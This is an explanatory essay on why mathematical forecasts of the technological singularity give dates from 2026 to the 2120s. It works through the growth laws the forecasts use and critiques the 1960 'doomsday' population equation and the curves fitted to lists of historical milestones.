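# Why mathematical models of the singularity give dates a century apart

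## What the models forecast and the growth curves they use

The technological singularity is a supposed time after which technology changes too fast for people to follow or to predict from present trends. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) traces the idea to two early passages. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 I. J. Good proposed a mechanism: a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion".

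Since 1960, researchers have tried to predict when the singularity will happen. Most fit a curve to long-term data and extend it into the future. Their dates range from November 2026 to the 2120s. Some of the models instead forecast when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

To predict the year of the singularity, a modeller has to choose a quantity (such as world population or computing power per dollar), a growth law that relates its size to its speed of growth, and an endpoint, the level or event that counts as arrival. The calculation also needs starting values for the quantity's size and speed of growth. Unless these are tied to a calendar date, the model gives only a length of time, not a year. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model of AI progress, for example, counts from when machines reach near-human ability. Sandberg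 calculates that its equations then reach infinity in 4.6 years at one level of spending on AI, 11 years at a tenth of that spending and 21.5 years at a hundredth.

### One word for several events

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in use:

- A. Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
- B. Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of still better technology.
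- C. Intelligence explosion: Good's loop, in which smarter systems make themselves smarter.
- D. Superintelligence: minds smarter than human ones appear, by whatever route.
- E. Prediction horizon: change becomes so fast, or the new minds so superior, that nobody today can foresee what follows.
- F. Phase transition: the world shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance one in which AI succeeds humanity.
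- G. Complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings growing rewards and growing instability, and ends in a crisis.
- H. Inflexion point: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the point where acceleration turns into slowdown.
- I. Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in a finite time.

He sees three main clusters of meanings: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Many writers mix several meanings, and some of the meanings conflict. For example, change is fastest at the singularity and slows from then on under definition H, but it never slows under definition I.

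Meaning I comes from mathematics, where a finite-time singularity is a date at which the formula for a growing quantity reaches infinity. The infinity is a property of the equation, not of the world, and Sandberg notes that few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible. He also complains that critics, misled by the shared word, have dismissed every technological singularity as unphysical, when most versions involve no infinity.

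Economists have a less extreme version of the singularity, a sharp and lasting rise in economic growth. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) considers the idea that this will happen once growth in computing and AI crosses some boundary. For his tests, Nordhaus set the threshold at 20% growth a year, which doubles an economy in a little under four years. This definition doesn't require any quantity to become infinite or a judgment about whether a machine is smarter than a person.

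The same year can also stand for different events, even in one author's work. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, set the singularity at 2045 and described the machine intelligence created that year as a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Penguin's description of his 2024 book keeps the 2045 date, but the event is now people connecting their brains directly to AI and enhancing their intelligence a millionfold. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that nothing obvious happens at the original factor of a billion, and that it is unclear why the changes Kurzweil expects in the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough to count as the singularity.

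Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025) reprints an analysis of lists of turning points in cosmic, biological and human history. His formula for the rate of these turning points reaches infinity in 2029 for one list and 2027 for another. That is meaning I, but Korotayev interprets the date as meaning H, the point after which the pace of change begins a long slowdown. *Мир стоит на пороге эпохи технологической сингулярности* ("The world is on the threshold of the era of technological singularity"), by Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025), considers 2027 to 2029 as the time when human-level AI might arrive and open an era of singularity. In Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, a curve of the same family gives a date of about 2040 for the web's transition into a "global brain" for humanity.

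Two forecast dates twenty years apart may be compatible, because one may be for the invention of a machine and the other for its effect on the economy.

### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Nearly all the forecasts use one of three growth laws. A point made by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot in 1960, and taken up by Roodman (2020) in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, helps explain them. If two populations each grow at 2% a year, the two together also grow at 2%. This kind of growth doesn't depend on how the members affect one another. When they do affect one another, a larger total population can make growth faster or slower.

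Without interaction, a quantity grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time stays the same. At 2% a year it doubles every 35 years, whether it starts at a thousand or a billion.

Logistic growth is what competition produces. Growth looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling, which may be a food supply or, in an example of Sandberg's, the finite number of useful facts there are to discover about nature. With C for the ceiling, x for the quantity and r for a constant, the equation is

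dx/dt = r·x·(C − x)

The percentage growth rate, r·(C − x), falls from the start. The absolute yearly increase keeps rising until x reaches half the ceiling, C, and then shrinks. When x is a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 90% of its starting value, and with noisy data nobody could tell the curve from an exponential one.

Hyperbolic growth comes from cooperation: people copy each other's inventions, so a larger population is a more inventive one. Here the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity itself. The general form is

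dx/dt = a·x^(1+k)

where a is a constant and k is the feedback exponent, the number that says how strongly the growth rate rises with size. Dividing by x gives the growth rate, g = a·x^k. With k = 0 size drops out and growth is exponential. With k = 1 a doubling of size doubles the growth rate, and with k = 0.5 it raises the growth rate by about 41%. A negative k means that percentage growth slows as the quantity gets bigger.

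The economist Michael Kremer's model, as Sandberg describes it, gives a reason to expect k to be above zero. It assumes that the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people, since more people have more ideas. It also assumes that population always expands until output per person is back at subsistence, so population growth keeps pace with technological growth. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which means k = 1. A modified logistic model can also produce k above zero. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, start with a ceiling on population that people can raise by farming, burning fossil fuels and developing vaccines. If the ceiling rises faster than in proportion to population, it stops restraining growth and the logistic equation becomes hyperbolic.

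Doubling times have shortened over some stretches of the historical record. World population took 123 years to grow from one billion to two, and only 47 to grow from two billion to four, according to Johansen and Sornette's figures.

However, acceleration alone does not produce a finite-time singularity. Sandberg shows that if the growth rate rises with the logarithm of size, the quantity grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. The same is true of Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. If the growth rate rises with the square of the logarithm, the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Any fixed k above zero, however small, also produces a finite-time singularity.

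### From a growth law to a waiting time

For hyperbolic growth the wait follows from the equation in a few lines. Write x₀ for today's level, divide both sides of dx/dt = a·x^(1+k) by x^(1+k), and integrate from today to a time t years ahead:

x^(−k) = x₀^(−k) − k·a·t

As x goes to infinity the left side goes to zero. The right side is zero when

t = x₀^(−k) / (k·a) = 1 / (k·a·x₀^k)

and a·x₀^k is just the current growth rate g. The time left before the singularity is therefore

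t = 1 / (k·g)

Roodman gives the same solution with other letters, B for the feedback exponent and s for the constant.

Suppose growth is 2% a year now. With k = 1 the singularity is 1/(1 × 0.02) = 50 years away, and with k = 0.5 it is 100 years away. When k = 1, the quantity doubles in 25 years, then in 12.5, then in 6.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 50 years. When k = 0.5, the first doubling takes about 29 years and the later doubling times shorten more slowly. The growth rate g has to be the one on the fitted curve. If actual growth has dropped below the curve, using the latest measured rate in the formula gives a different date from the one the curve gives.

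The date this formula gives is the point at which the modelled quantity becomes infinite, so the modeller doesn't have to choose a threshold. But neither population nor output can become infinite, which leaves it unclear what the date refers to. Some economists reject such equations for this reason. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whom Sandberg quotes, hold that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible and that a plausible account of how knowledge grows must exclude it. Sandberg thinks this requirement is too strict. Newton's theory of gravity also has infinities, and physicists take them as a sign of where the theory stops applying. A growth equation can likewise fit the past well and then fail near the singularity, when factors outside the model become dominant.

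That seems right as a defence of the equation, but it makes the date much less meaningful. Something has to change before the singular year, and the equation doesn't show what. Johansen and Sornette interpret the singularity as an abrupt change of regime, comparable to a phase transition in physics, and think the transition may have begun around 1970, about eighty years before their date. Roodman allows for two opposite outcomes. Output may rise enormously without becoming infinite, most plausibly because of AI, or the economy may undermine some resource it depends on and collapse.

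Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so here the modeller must name an endpoint. Call it T. After n years at a yearly growth rate g the quantity has reached x·(1+g)^n. Setting that equal to T and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(T/x) / ln(1+g)

At 2% growth a year, a tenfold increase takes 116 years and a thousandfold increase takes 349. At the pace Kurzweil reports for information technology, a doubling about every year, a billionfold increase takes about 30 years. The formula works for any T, and nothing in the growth curve makes one value of T more significant than another. On a logistic curve, the quantity reaches T only if T is below the ceiling.

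### The main forecasts

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot extrapolated world population. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report uses the computation done by brains and by evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model, and then estimates when someone could afford it. In 2016, Michael Gillings, Martin Hilbert and Darrell Kemp compared the world's digital storage with the information in the DNA of all living things. Korotayev first published his analysis in a 2018 article, and Nordhaus's 2015 working paper became a journal article in 2021.

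| Forecast | Published | Quantity | Growth law | Event dated | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | 1960 | World population | Hyperbolic | Population reaches infinity in the formula | 13 November 2026 |
| Korotayev | 2018 | Rate of historical turning points | Hyperbolic | Pace of change peaks, then slows | 2027 or 2029 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Power of information technology | Exponential | Machine intelligence created that year is a billion times all human intelligence of 2005 | 2045 |
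| Roodman | 2020 | Gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) | Hyperbolic, with random shocks | Output reaches infinity in the formula | 2047 (median) |
| Johansen and Sornette | 2001 | World population, world output and share prices | Hyperbolic, with oscillations | Abrupt change of regime | 2052, plus or minus 10 years |
| Cotra | 2020 | Computation that a developer can afford for training | Exponential, with limits | Training a transformative AI model becomes affordable | Early 2050s (median) |
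| Nordhaus | 2015, 2021 | Share of national income that goes to capital | Straight line | Economic growth passes 20% a year | Around 2100 or later |
| Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp | 2016 | Stored digital information | Exponential | Digital storage matches the information in all DNA | About 2126 (110 years from 2016) |

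## Population growth and the predicted date of 13 November 2026

The oldest forecast in the table is also the first to fall due. In November 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that a hyperbola fitted them well:

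N = 179 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is world population in billions and t is the calendar year. As t approaches 2026.87, the bracket approaches zero and N approaches infinity. The three constants come from a least-squares fit, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between a curve and its data. The typical gap was about 7%. The exponent of 0.99 is the reciprocal of the feedback exponent k, so k is about 1.01 and doubling the population roughly doubles its growth rate.

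The year 1960 is 66.87 years before the formula's date of 2026.87. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 by 64.1 gives the formula's population for 1960, 2.79 billion. In the table below, the real populations up to 1990 are the ones Kremer (1993) used in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and the last two are rounded modern estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Real population compared with the formula |
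|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 8% above |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 13% above |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 12% above |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 6% above |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.1 | 11% below |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 71% below |

On this curve, the population always takes about half the time left before the predicted date to double. Starting in 1960, doubling takes 34 years, but starting in 2020 it takes only three and a half.

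The precise day was partly a joke. The 0.87 in the formula corresponds to mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. In Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that von Foerster's article gives a margin of plus or minus five and a half years, or from spring 2021 to spring 2032.

Even that margin is too narrow, because it assumes that the shape of the curve is known. Johansen and Sornette, working with data up to 2000, tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got usable fits with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit with a date near 2100 and an exponent of 1.17. Only the most recent data can distinguish between such dates. The year 1000 is 1,027 years before 2027 and 1,050 years before 2050, a difference of about 2%, and estimates of medieval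 population are nowhere near that accurate.

### Why a larger population might grow faster

The three engineers had only a loose argument for their growth law. They argued that people communicate and can form coalitions, until humanity as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature. They assumed that a larger coalition plays better, and used the data to estimate how much better.

Kremer's model supplied a more definite mechanism 33 years later. Its simplest version starts with a farming economy on a fixed amount of land. If A is the level of technology and p is population, output is

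Y = A·p^α

where α is less than 1, since each extra farmer on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is then A·p^(α−1), which falls as population rises. Since population in the model always expands until people are back at subsistence, better technology ends up as more people and not as richer people. With α at two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

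The other half of the model ties the growth rate of technology to the number of people. An invention costs the same to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so everyone can use everyone else's inventions. If b is each person's inventiveness, which Kremer holds constant, technology grows at the rate b·p. Putting the two halves together gives

growth rate of population = b·p / (1 − α)

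Here k is 1, very close to the exponent that the engineers had found by curve fitting.

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates going back a million years. Across 37 periods, annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each extra billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. With that slope and the 1990 population, the waiting-time formula gives 36 years, which again puts the singularity in 2026.

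The early population figures are rough, though. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) notes that they rest on sparse archaeological evidence and on assumptions about technology, land use and population density. Kremer argues that random errors would weaken the relation he found, not create it. He adds that the scholars who compiled the figures expected a different pattern, in which population jumps after a great invention and then levels off. These arguments defend the accelerating shape well, but they give less support to the assumption that technology sets the limit on population, because the compilers seem to have assumed this too.

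Another problem is that many things rose along with population. Kremer therefore looked at regions that had lost all contact with one another, which Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* presents as a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If people are the source of ideas, the regions with more land, and so more people at the start, should have reached higher levels of technology and denser populations, and they did. This is better evidence than the time series, but there are only a handful of cases, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

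A rival explanation is that existing technology speeds up further technological progress, regardless of population size. Kremer calculates that this would match the population record only if a doubling of technology raised its growth rate eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without such an acceleration.

Inventions have never come evenly from the world's people, which may seem a stronger objection. Ancient Greece, Song China and eighteenth-century England produced far more than their share. Kremer can accept this because the model needs only a stable average over long periods, and because ideas spread between countries. His example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but was rich because it could use other countries' inventions.

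### How rising incomes broke the loop

More people produce more ideas, which raise output and allow the population to grow further. The link from ideas back to population broke down in the second half of the twentieth century because richer societies stopped using their extra output to raise more children.

Kremer's fuller model allows for this. Population no longer adjusts instantly to technology, but grows at a rate that depends on income and peaks at a middling income level. While technology improves slowly, population keeps up and income hardly rises. But technology improves faster as population grows, and eventually population would have to grow faster than its maximum rate to keep income at the old level. From then on, income rises well above that level and family size falls. Kremer cites several reasons from earlier research for the fall in family size: higher wages mean parents give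 up more income for each hour spent raising children, women's earning power rises relative to men's, parents invest in education, and support between the generations changes.

In Kremer's data, world population growth rose from 1.3% a year in the 1940s to 1.8% in the 1950s and 2.0% in the 1960s, then fell to 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.8% in the 1980s. Demographers call the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition. According to TechSpot, by the 1980s fertility in developed countries had dropped below the level needed to replace each generation, and the transition was speeding up elsewhere. Kremer published his model in 1993, long after growth had peaked, so it did not predict the slowdown, but it does explain why growth slowed while incomes were rising. Older theories of overpopulation would have led one to expect famine instead.

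### The curve's record from 1960 to 2026

Demographers disliked the 1960 article from the start. Some objected that the population's doubling time can't keep shrinking, because a pregnancy takes nine months. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) quotes the public health expert Harold Dorn, who predicted in 1962 that events would show the forecast to be unreliable in record time.

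Dorn was wrong about the speed of population growth. Conventional forecasts were repeatedly too low through the 1960s and 1970s, and the doomsday equation did better. *Papers on World Population*, by Stuart Umpleby, lists two checks published in *Science*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. The population was ahead of the equation in both years, at about 4 billion compared with a predicted 3.59 billion in 1975, and about 5 billion compared with 4.66 billion in 1987.

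By then, the growth law had already failed. To stay on the curve, population had to grow by an average of 1.6% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s. Actual growth was faster than required in the 1960s, about as fast as required in the 1970s and much too slow in the 1980s. Population was still above the curve in 1987 only because it had built up a lead earlier. Checking the growth rate instead of the total could have revealed the failure about ten years before population fell below the curve.

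The predicted and actual populations crossed in the mid-1990s. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, dates the loss of accuracy to about 1993, and *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) also finds that the formula held until the 1990s. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms, 2010) added the data since 1960, found that they no longer supported the model, and proposed curves that level off. On 13 November 2026 about 8.3 billion people were alive. The formula's margin of error extends to 2032, but the population is growing by less than 1% a year, too slowly for the prediction to come true by then.

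A month before the predicted date, *Science* published a retrospective by the economist Javier Birchenall. According to TechSpot's account, the link between population size and growth rate began to weaken in the mid-1960s, and adding United Nations figures up to 2023 also weakens the relation Kremer found. Those years are a tiny part of a million-year record, but they contain by far the largest populations, so they strongly influence the fitted line. Slashdot quotes Birchenall's conclusion that the equation's failure is a warning against "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances".

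### Forecast or warning

Luis Rocha replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that Birchenall had missed the joke. Rocha had discussed the article with von Foerster, and recalls that he wanted to show how hopeless it is to assume that a society will carry on unchanged, and to urge people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did. TIME reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not expect humanity to multiply to infinity.

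The article partly supports Rocha. Its subtitle is conditional, saying that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over two millennia. It ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a social control mechanism to hold population steady, and calculates that this would mean halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. Shendruk puts today's global birth rate at roughly half of the 1960 level, so the proposed reduction has more or less happened. In Cohen's view, it happened because people chose to have fewer children, a possibility von Foerster had not allowed for. Population still grows because death rates also fell.

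But von Foerster and his co-authors also wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and that technology would, with "considerable confidence", keep up with population for at least three more generations. So they meant the infinite population as a provocation, but they seriously expected the growth law to hold for at least some decades. Rocha's reply shows that von Foerster didn't believe in an absurd date. It doesn't show that the growth law is right, and that is the part other forecasters have borrowed.

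### A refit that ends in a peak

The physicist Victor Yakovenko has since refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BC to 2023. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), he plots 1/N, the inverse of population, against time. If N = C/(T − t), then 1/N = (T − t)/C, a straight line that reaches zero in the singular year T. Any departure from hyperbolic growth bends the line.

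From 1700 to 2000, the data lie close to such a line, which reaches zero in 2030. Before 1700, they follow a much slower curve with a singularity in 3130. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Between 1700 and 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose by 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people.

Yakovenko's figures are hard to reconcile with the 1960 article's claim that Elizabeth I could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 110 years, and Charlemagne to within 300. A forecaster in 1700 who extended Yakovenko's slower curve would have been wrong by eleven centuries. The figures also show the strength of the feedback roughly quadrupling around 1700, which Kremer's simple model can't explain because it assumes constant inventiveness per person.

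After 2000 the points bend away from the line. Yakovenko deals with this by replacing T − t with

√((T − t)² + 32²)

Far from 2030, this expression is nearly the same as T − t, but it never drops below 32 years, so population never becomes infinite. Instead, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then declines as fast as it rose, to 5.82 billion in 2062. Yakovenko suggests that population had to stop following the hyperbola once the time scale of its growth fell to the length of a human life.

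Early evidence counts against the predicted peak. The curve gives about 8.19 billion people for November 2026, but the world already has about 8.3 billion, more than the predicted maximum. That gap is small, and part of it may come from Yakovenko's use of the World Bank series, which gives slightly lower figures than the United Nations one. The growth rate is stronger evidence, because the curve implies about 0.3% a year by now and the real rate is around 0.8%. In 2024 the United Nations expected the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko writes that a delay of a decade or two would leave his main findings intact, but the United Nations projection implies a delay of more than half a century.

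The steep decline after 2030 comes from the symmetry of the formula, not from data on births. Yakovenko smooths population itself, but the physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier smoothed the yearly increase in population, which makes population level off without declining. Yakovenko rejects this version because the yearly increase peaked decades before 2030. Both agreed that growth had been hyperbolic, but they got different projections because they removed the infinity in different ways.

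### Hyperbolic models of other quantities

The engineers considered their extrapolation modest because it extended only 4% beyond the period their data covered, but it included infinitely many doublings, as any hyperbola does before it reaches its singularity. The actual population has doubled only once since 1960, from 3 billion to 6 billion before the end of the century. The curve's good fit to two thousand years of data was therefore a test of almost none of the growth on which the date depended. Any hyperbolic extrapolation to a singularity has the same weakness, whatever quantity it describes.

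Hyperbolic fits to world output, such as Roodman's, also rely on some of the same evidence as the fits to population. While most people lived near subsistence, output rose and fell with population. DeLong (1998), who estimated world output back to prehistory, also gives the same early population figures as Kremer. The fact that both histories look hyperbolic before about 1800 is therefore largely a single observation.

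The failure of the population curve doesn't refute the other models. People had fewer children as they grew richer, but that doesn't affect whether more researchers produce faster progress. In one version of Kremer's model, technology keeps accelerating after population growth peaks, because the population is still rising, and the gains raise income per person. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) accepts that the slowdown in population growth cancelled the original singularity, but suggests that AI could restart the loop by turning money into researchers without more people. The 1960 equation might then apply again in the same form but with different constants, because the original constants describe how fast people turned better technology into more children.

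## Dates drawn from lists of historical milestones

The 1960 forecast extended a curve through population estimates. Another group of forecasts applies the same kind of curve to the pace of history, meaning how often turning points occur, such as the origin of life, the invention of agriculture or the Industrial Revolution. No census of turning points exists, so these forecasts depend on lists that their authors compiled by judgment.

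### How a list becomes a date

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, published the best-known list in 2002. Its 28 entries run from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dates to 1995. Kurzweil reproduced the list without the Big Bang in his 2005 book. He plotted the time from each milestone to the next and called the trend exponential. He didn't calculate a date from it, and based his date of 2045 on computer hardware instead.

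Korotayev did calculate one, using a step that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had introduced in 2003. Modis dates the Industrial Revolution to 1775 and the next milestone, a cluster that includes modern physics, electricity and the car, to 1900. The gap is 125 years. One divided by the gap gives a rate of 0.008 turning points a year, and the same division gives a rate for every other milestone except the last. Korotayev then looked for the singular year t* that lets a curve of this form fit the rates most closely:

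y = C / (t* − t)^β

Here y is the rate, t is the calendar year, and C and β are constants. He did this for Modis's list and for one that Panov had compiled, which runs from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991.

| List | Entries | C | β | Singular year | Share of variation the curve accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, as used by Kurzweil | 27 | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 99.89% |
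| Panov | 20 | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 99.91% |

Since β is so close to 1, Korotayev drops it. In the simplified formula, the wait for the next turning point is about half the time left until the singularity. With 2,000 years left, turning points come roughly once a millennium, and with 200 years left they come roughly once a century.

The rule, applied to Modis's list and continued past the Internet in 1995, puts the next turning points in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, with infinitely many more before the end of 2029. Each should be as important as the Internet. Korotayev expects a slowdown instead, like the one in population growth, and argues that it has already begun.

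### What a 99.9% fit leaves open

The fit looks better than it is because the data cover a wide range. The time left until 2029 shrinks from ten billion years at the first entry to 79 years at the last entry with a measured rate. A curve can account for nearly all the variation just by having gaps of millions of years between milestones in the age of the dinosaurs and gaps of decades in the twentieth century.

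Individual gaps are much less regular. The formula implies 102 million years between the first mammals and the first flowering plants, but the list has 71 million. It implies 1.1 million years between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*, and the list has 1.6 million.

Errors of this size greatly affect the date. If C stays at 2.054, each gap gives its own estimate of the singular year, equal to the milestone's year plus 2.054 times the gap that follows it.

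| Milestone in Modis's list | Year | Gap to the next milestone | Singular year implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek democracy, Buddha | About 440 BC | 997 years | 1611 |
| Fall of Rome, invention of zero | 560 | 901 years | 2411 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 1461 | 314 years | 2106 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1775 | 125 years | 2032 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1900 | 50 years | 2003 |
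| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 years | 2042 |

The last few rows imply different dates, and 2029 falls between them. As with the population curve, the older entries give almost no information about where the curve ends.

### Modis's forecast of a slowdown

Modis himself thinks there will be no singularity. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he returns to his original 28 milestones and assumes that all of them are equally important. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, so the complexity added is a constant divided by that time. Apart from the constant, this is the rate that Korotayev uses.

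Modis plots it against the number of the milestone (first, second, third and so on), and not against the calendar. He fits two curves. One is exponential. The other is bell-shaped, like the increments of a logistic curve. Each curve gives dates for the next five milestones:

| Milestone | Logistic curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
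| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

The exponential curve is a hyperbola when plotted against time. If the rate rises by a fixed percentage with every milestone, each gap between milestones is a fixed fraction of the one before, and on this curve the gaps shrink to zero in about 2022.

All five dates predicted by the exponential curve have passed. Modis found no event in those years comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy, and concluded that the logistic curve was right. The missing milestones are strong evidence against the exponential curve but only weak evidence for the logistic one, which predicted no milestone before 2033. According to Modis, the two curves describe the data about equally well except for the most recent point, the 45-year gap between 1950 and 1995. The choice between 2015 and 2078 as the date of the 30th milestone therefore depends largely on that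 gap.

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone equal in importance to the Internet. It came ten years before the logistic model's date and fourteen years after the exponential model's. He refits the bell-shaped curve to 14 milestones in human history, beginning with the domestication of fire, and still finds that complexity is at its peak. The new fit puts the next milestone between 2050 and 2052, and the one after that between 2085 and 2092.

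The new entry doesn't clearly support a slowdown, though. The 28-year gap between the Internet and AI is shorter than the 45-year gap before it, so by Modis's own measure change was still accelerating. But it was accelerating too slowly to fit Korotayev's formula, which implies a gap of about 17 years. The comparison also depends on counting AI as one milestone. Listing the rise of deep learning and the arrival of chatbots separately would give shorter gaps and an earlier singularity.

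### Accelerating history or fading memory

People remember recent events better than distant ones, which could make the milestones on any list seem to accelerate. Modis raised this objection to his own work in 2012. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now will know what Facebook or the Internet was.

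In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber lists the first mechanical calculator in 1623, Charles Babbage's design for a programmable computer in the 1830s, the theory of computation and the first working computers around 1931 to 1941, and the World Wide Web in 1990. The gaps are roughly two centuries, one century and half a century. If they kept halving, the next breakthrough would have come in 2015 and the series would converge by about 2040. But Schmidhuber asks whether the pattern is a by-product of how people remember the past. His essay *2006* (2007) suggests that memory may give equal space to periods that become exponentially longer the further back they lie.

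This rule would produce Korotayev's curve even if history had not accelerated. If a list has one event 8,000 years ago, one 4,000 years ago, one 2,000 years ago, and so on, each gap is half the age of the event before it, so the rate of events is 2 divided by the age. That is a hyperbola with β = 1 and C = 2, and it reaches infinity when the author writes the list. Korotayev's two fits have almost these constants, and their singular dates fall within about thirty years of when Modis and Panov compiled their lists.

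Other dates tend to fall close to their authors' own time. Korotayev reports that the historian Henry Adams, writing in 1909, got 1921 from one version of his calculation, although another version gave 2025. Panov's own method gave 2004, and in 2001 Sergey Grinchenko put the singularity in 1981. This pattern is consistent with the lists reflecting when their authors lived, but there are too few cases to settle the matter.

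In reply to the memory objection, Modis argues that the most important events stay in memory, and that his forecast depends mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too recent for anyone to have forgotten a major one. That is a reasonable answer about forgetting, but it doesn't address how milestones are grouped. Modis's Renaissance entry combines the printing press, the European discovery of the Americas and the scientific method, which together took well over a century. An author who grouped recent developments as broadly might put the transistor, the Internet and AI into one entry, and most of the recent acceleration would disappear.

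Population growth can't confirm that the lists contain the right events. Alexey Fomin, whose calculations Korotayev uses, found that the world's population grew about 2.5 to 2.8 times between one of Panov's human-era revolutions and the next, while the gaps between revolutions shortened by a similar factor. Korotayev takes this as a sign that both belong to a single process. But population followed a hyperbola that would reach infinity around 2027, so any list whose gaps shrink steadily towards that date will show population multiplying by a constant factor from one entry to the next, whatever caused the spacing. The population figures are still evidence that human history accelerated until the 1960s.

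Korotayev's main defence is that two independent lists produce nearly the same fit. He had serious doubts about both lists, including their choice of events and their dates, and says he took them seriously only when he saw this agreement. Modis and Panov compiled them without knowing of each other's work and had no sources in common. Of Panov's 30 sources, 18 were works by Russian scientists published in Russian, while Modis used Western ones. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has more or less the same name and date in both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten entries and Panov has seven, and few of them match.

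This makes it unlikely that the curve comes from copying or from one author's taste. But both authors looked back from about 2000, and a bias in everyone's memory would affect both lists. The agreement on the date is also weaker than it looks.

### The same lists, refitted

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fitted the two lists again. They start from a theory in which new things arise as combinations of existing ones. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of things there are to combine. If larger combinations are less likely to succeed, in a fixed proportion α for each extra component, then every new milestone raises the rate of milestones by the same percentage:

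rate = ν·(1 + α)^M

M is the number of milestones so far and ν sets the time scale. Plotted against calendar time, this rate follows Korotayev's hyperbola with β = 1. The theory offers a possible cause for the curve, which the earlier work did not. But the memory rule leads to the same curve, so the fit doesn't favor either explanation.

For Modis's list, Bellina and colleagues get α = 0.67 and a singularity in 2058, plus or minus 18 years. For Panov's list, they get α = 0.84 and 2016, plus or minus 3 years. These dates are 42 years apart, while Korotayev's dates for the same two lists were two years apart.

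Twenty of those years come from a mistake by Bellina and colleagues, who count Modis's ages back from 2020. Modis counted from 2000, so 2058 should be about 2038. Most of the remaining difference comes from their method, which forces the curve through the last measured rate. Shortening the final gap in Modis's list by five years would make the date about ten years earlier. They conclude that statistical error makes a reliable singular date "almost impossible" to estimate. Their error margins don't include uncertainty about which events belong on the list.

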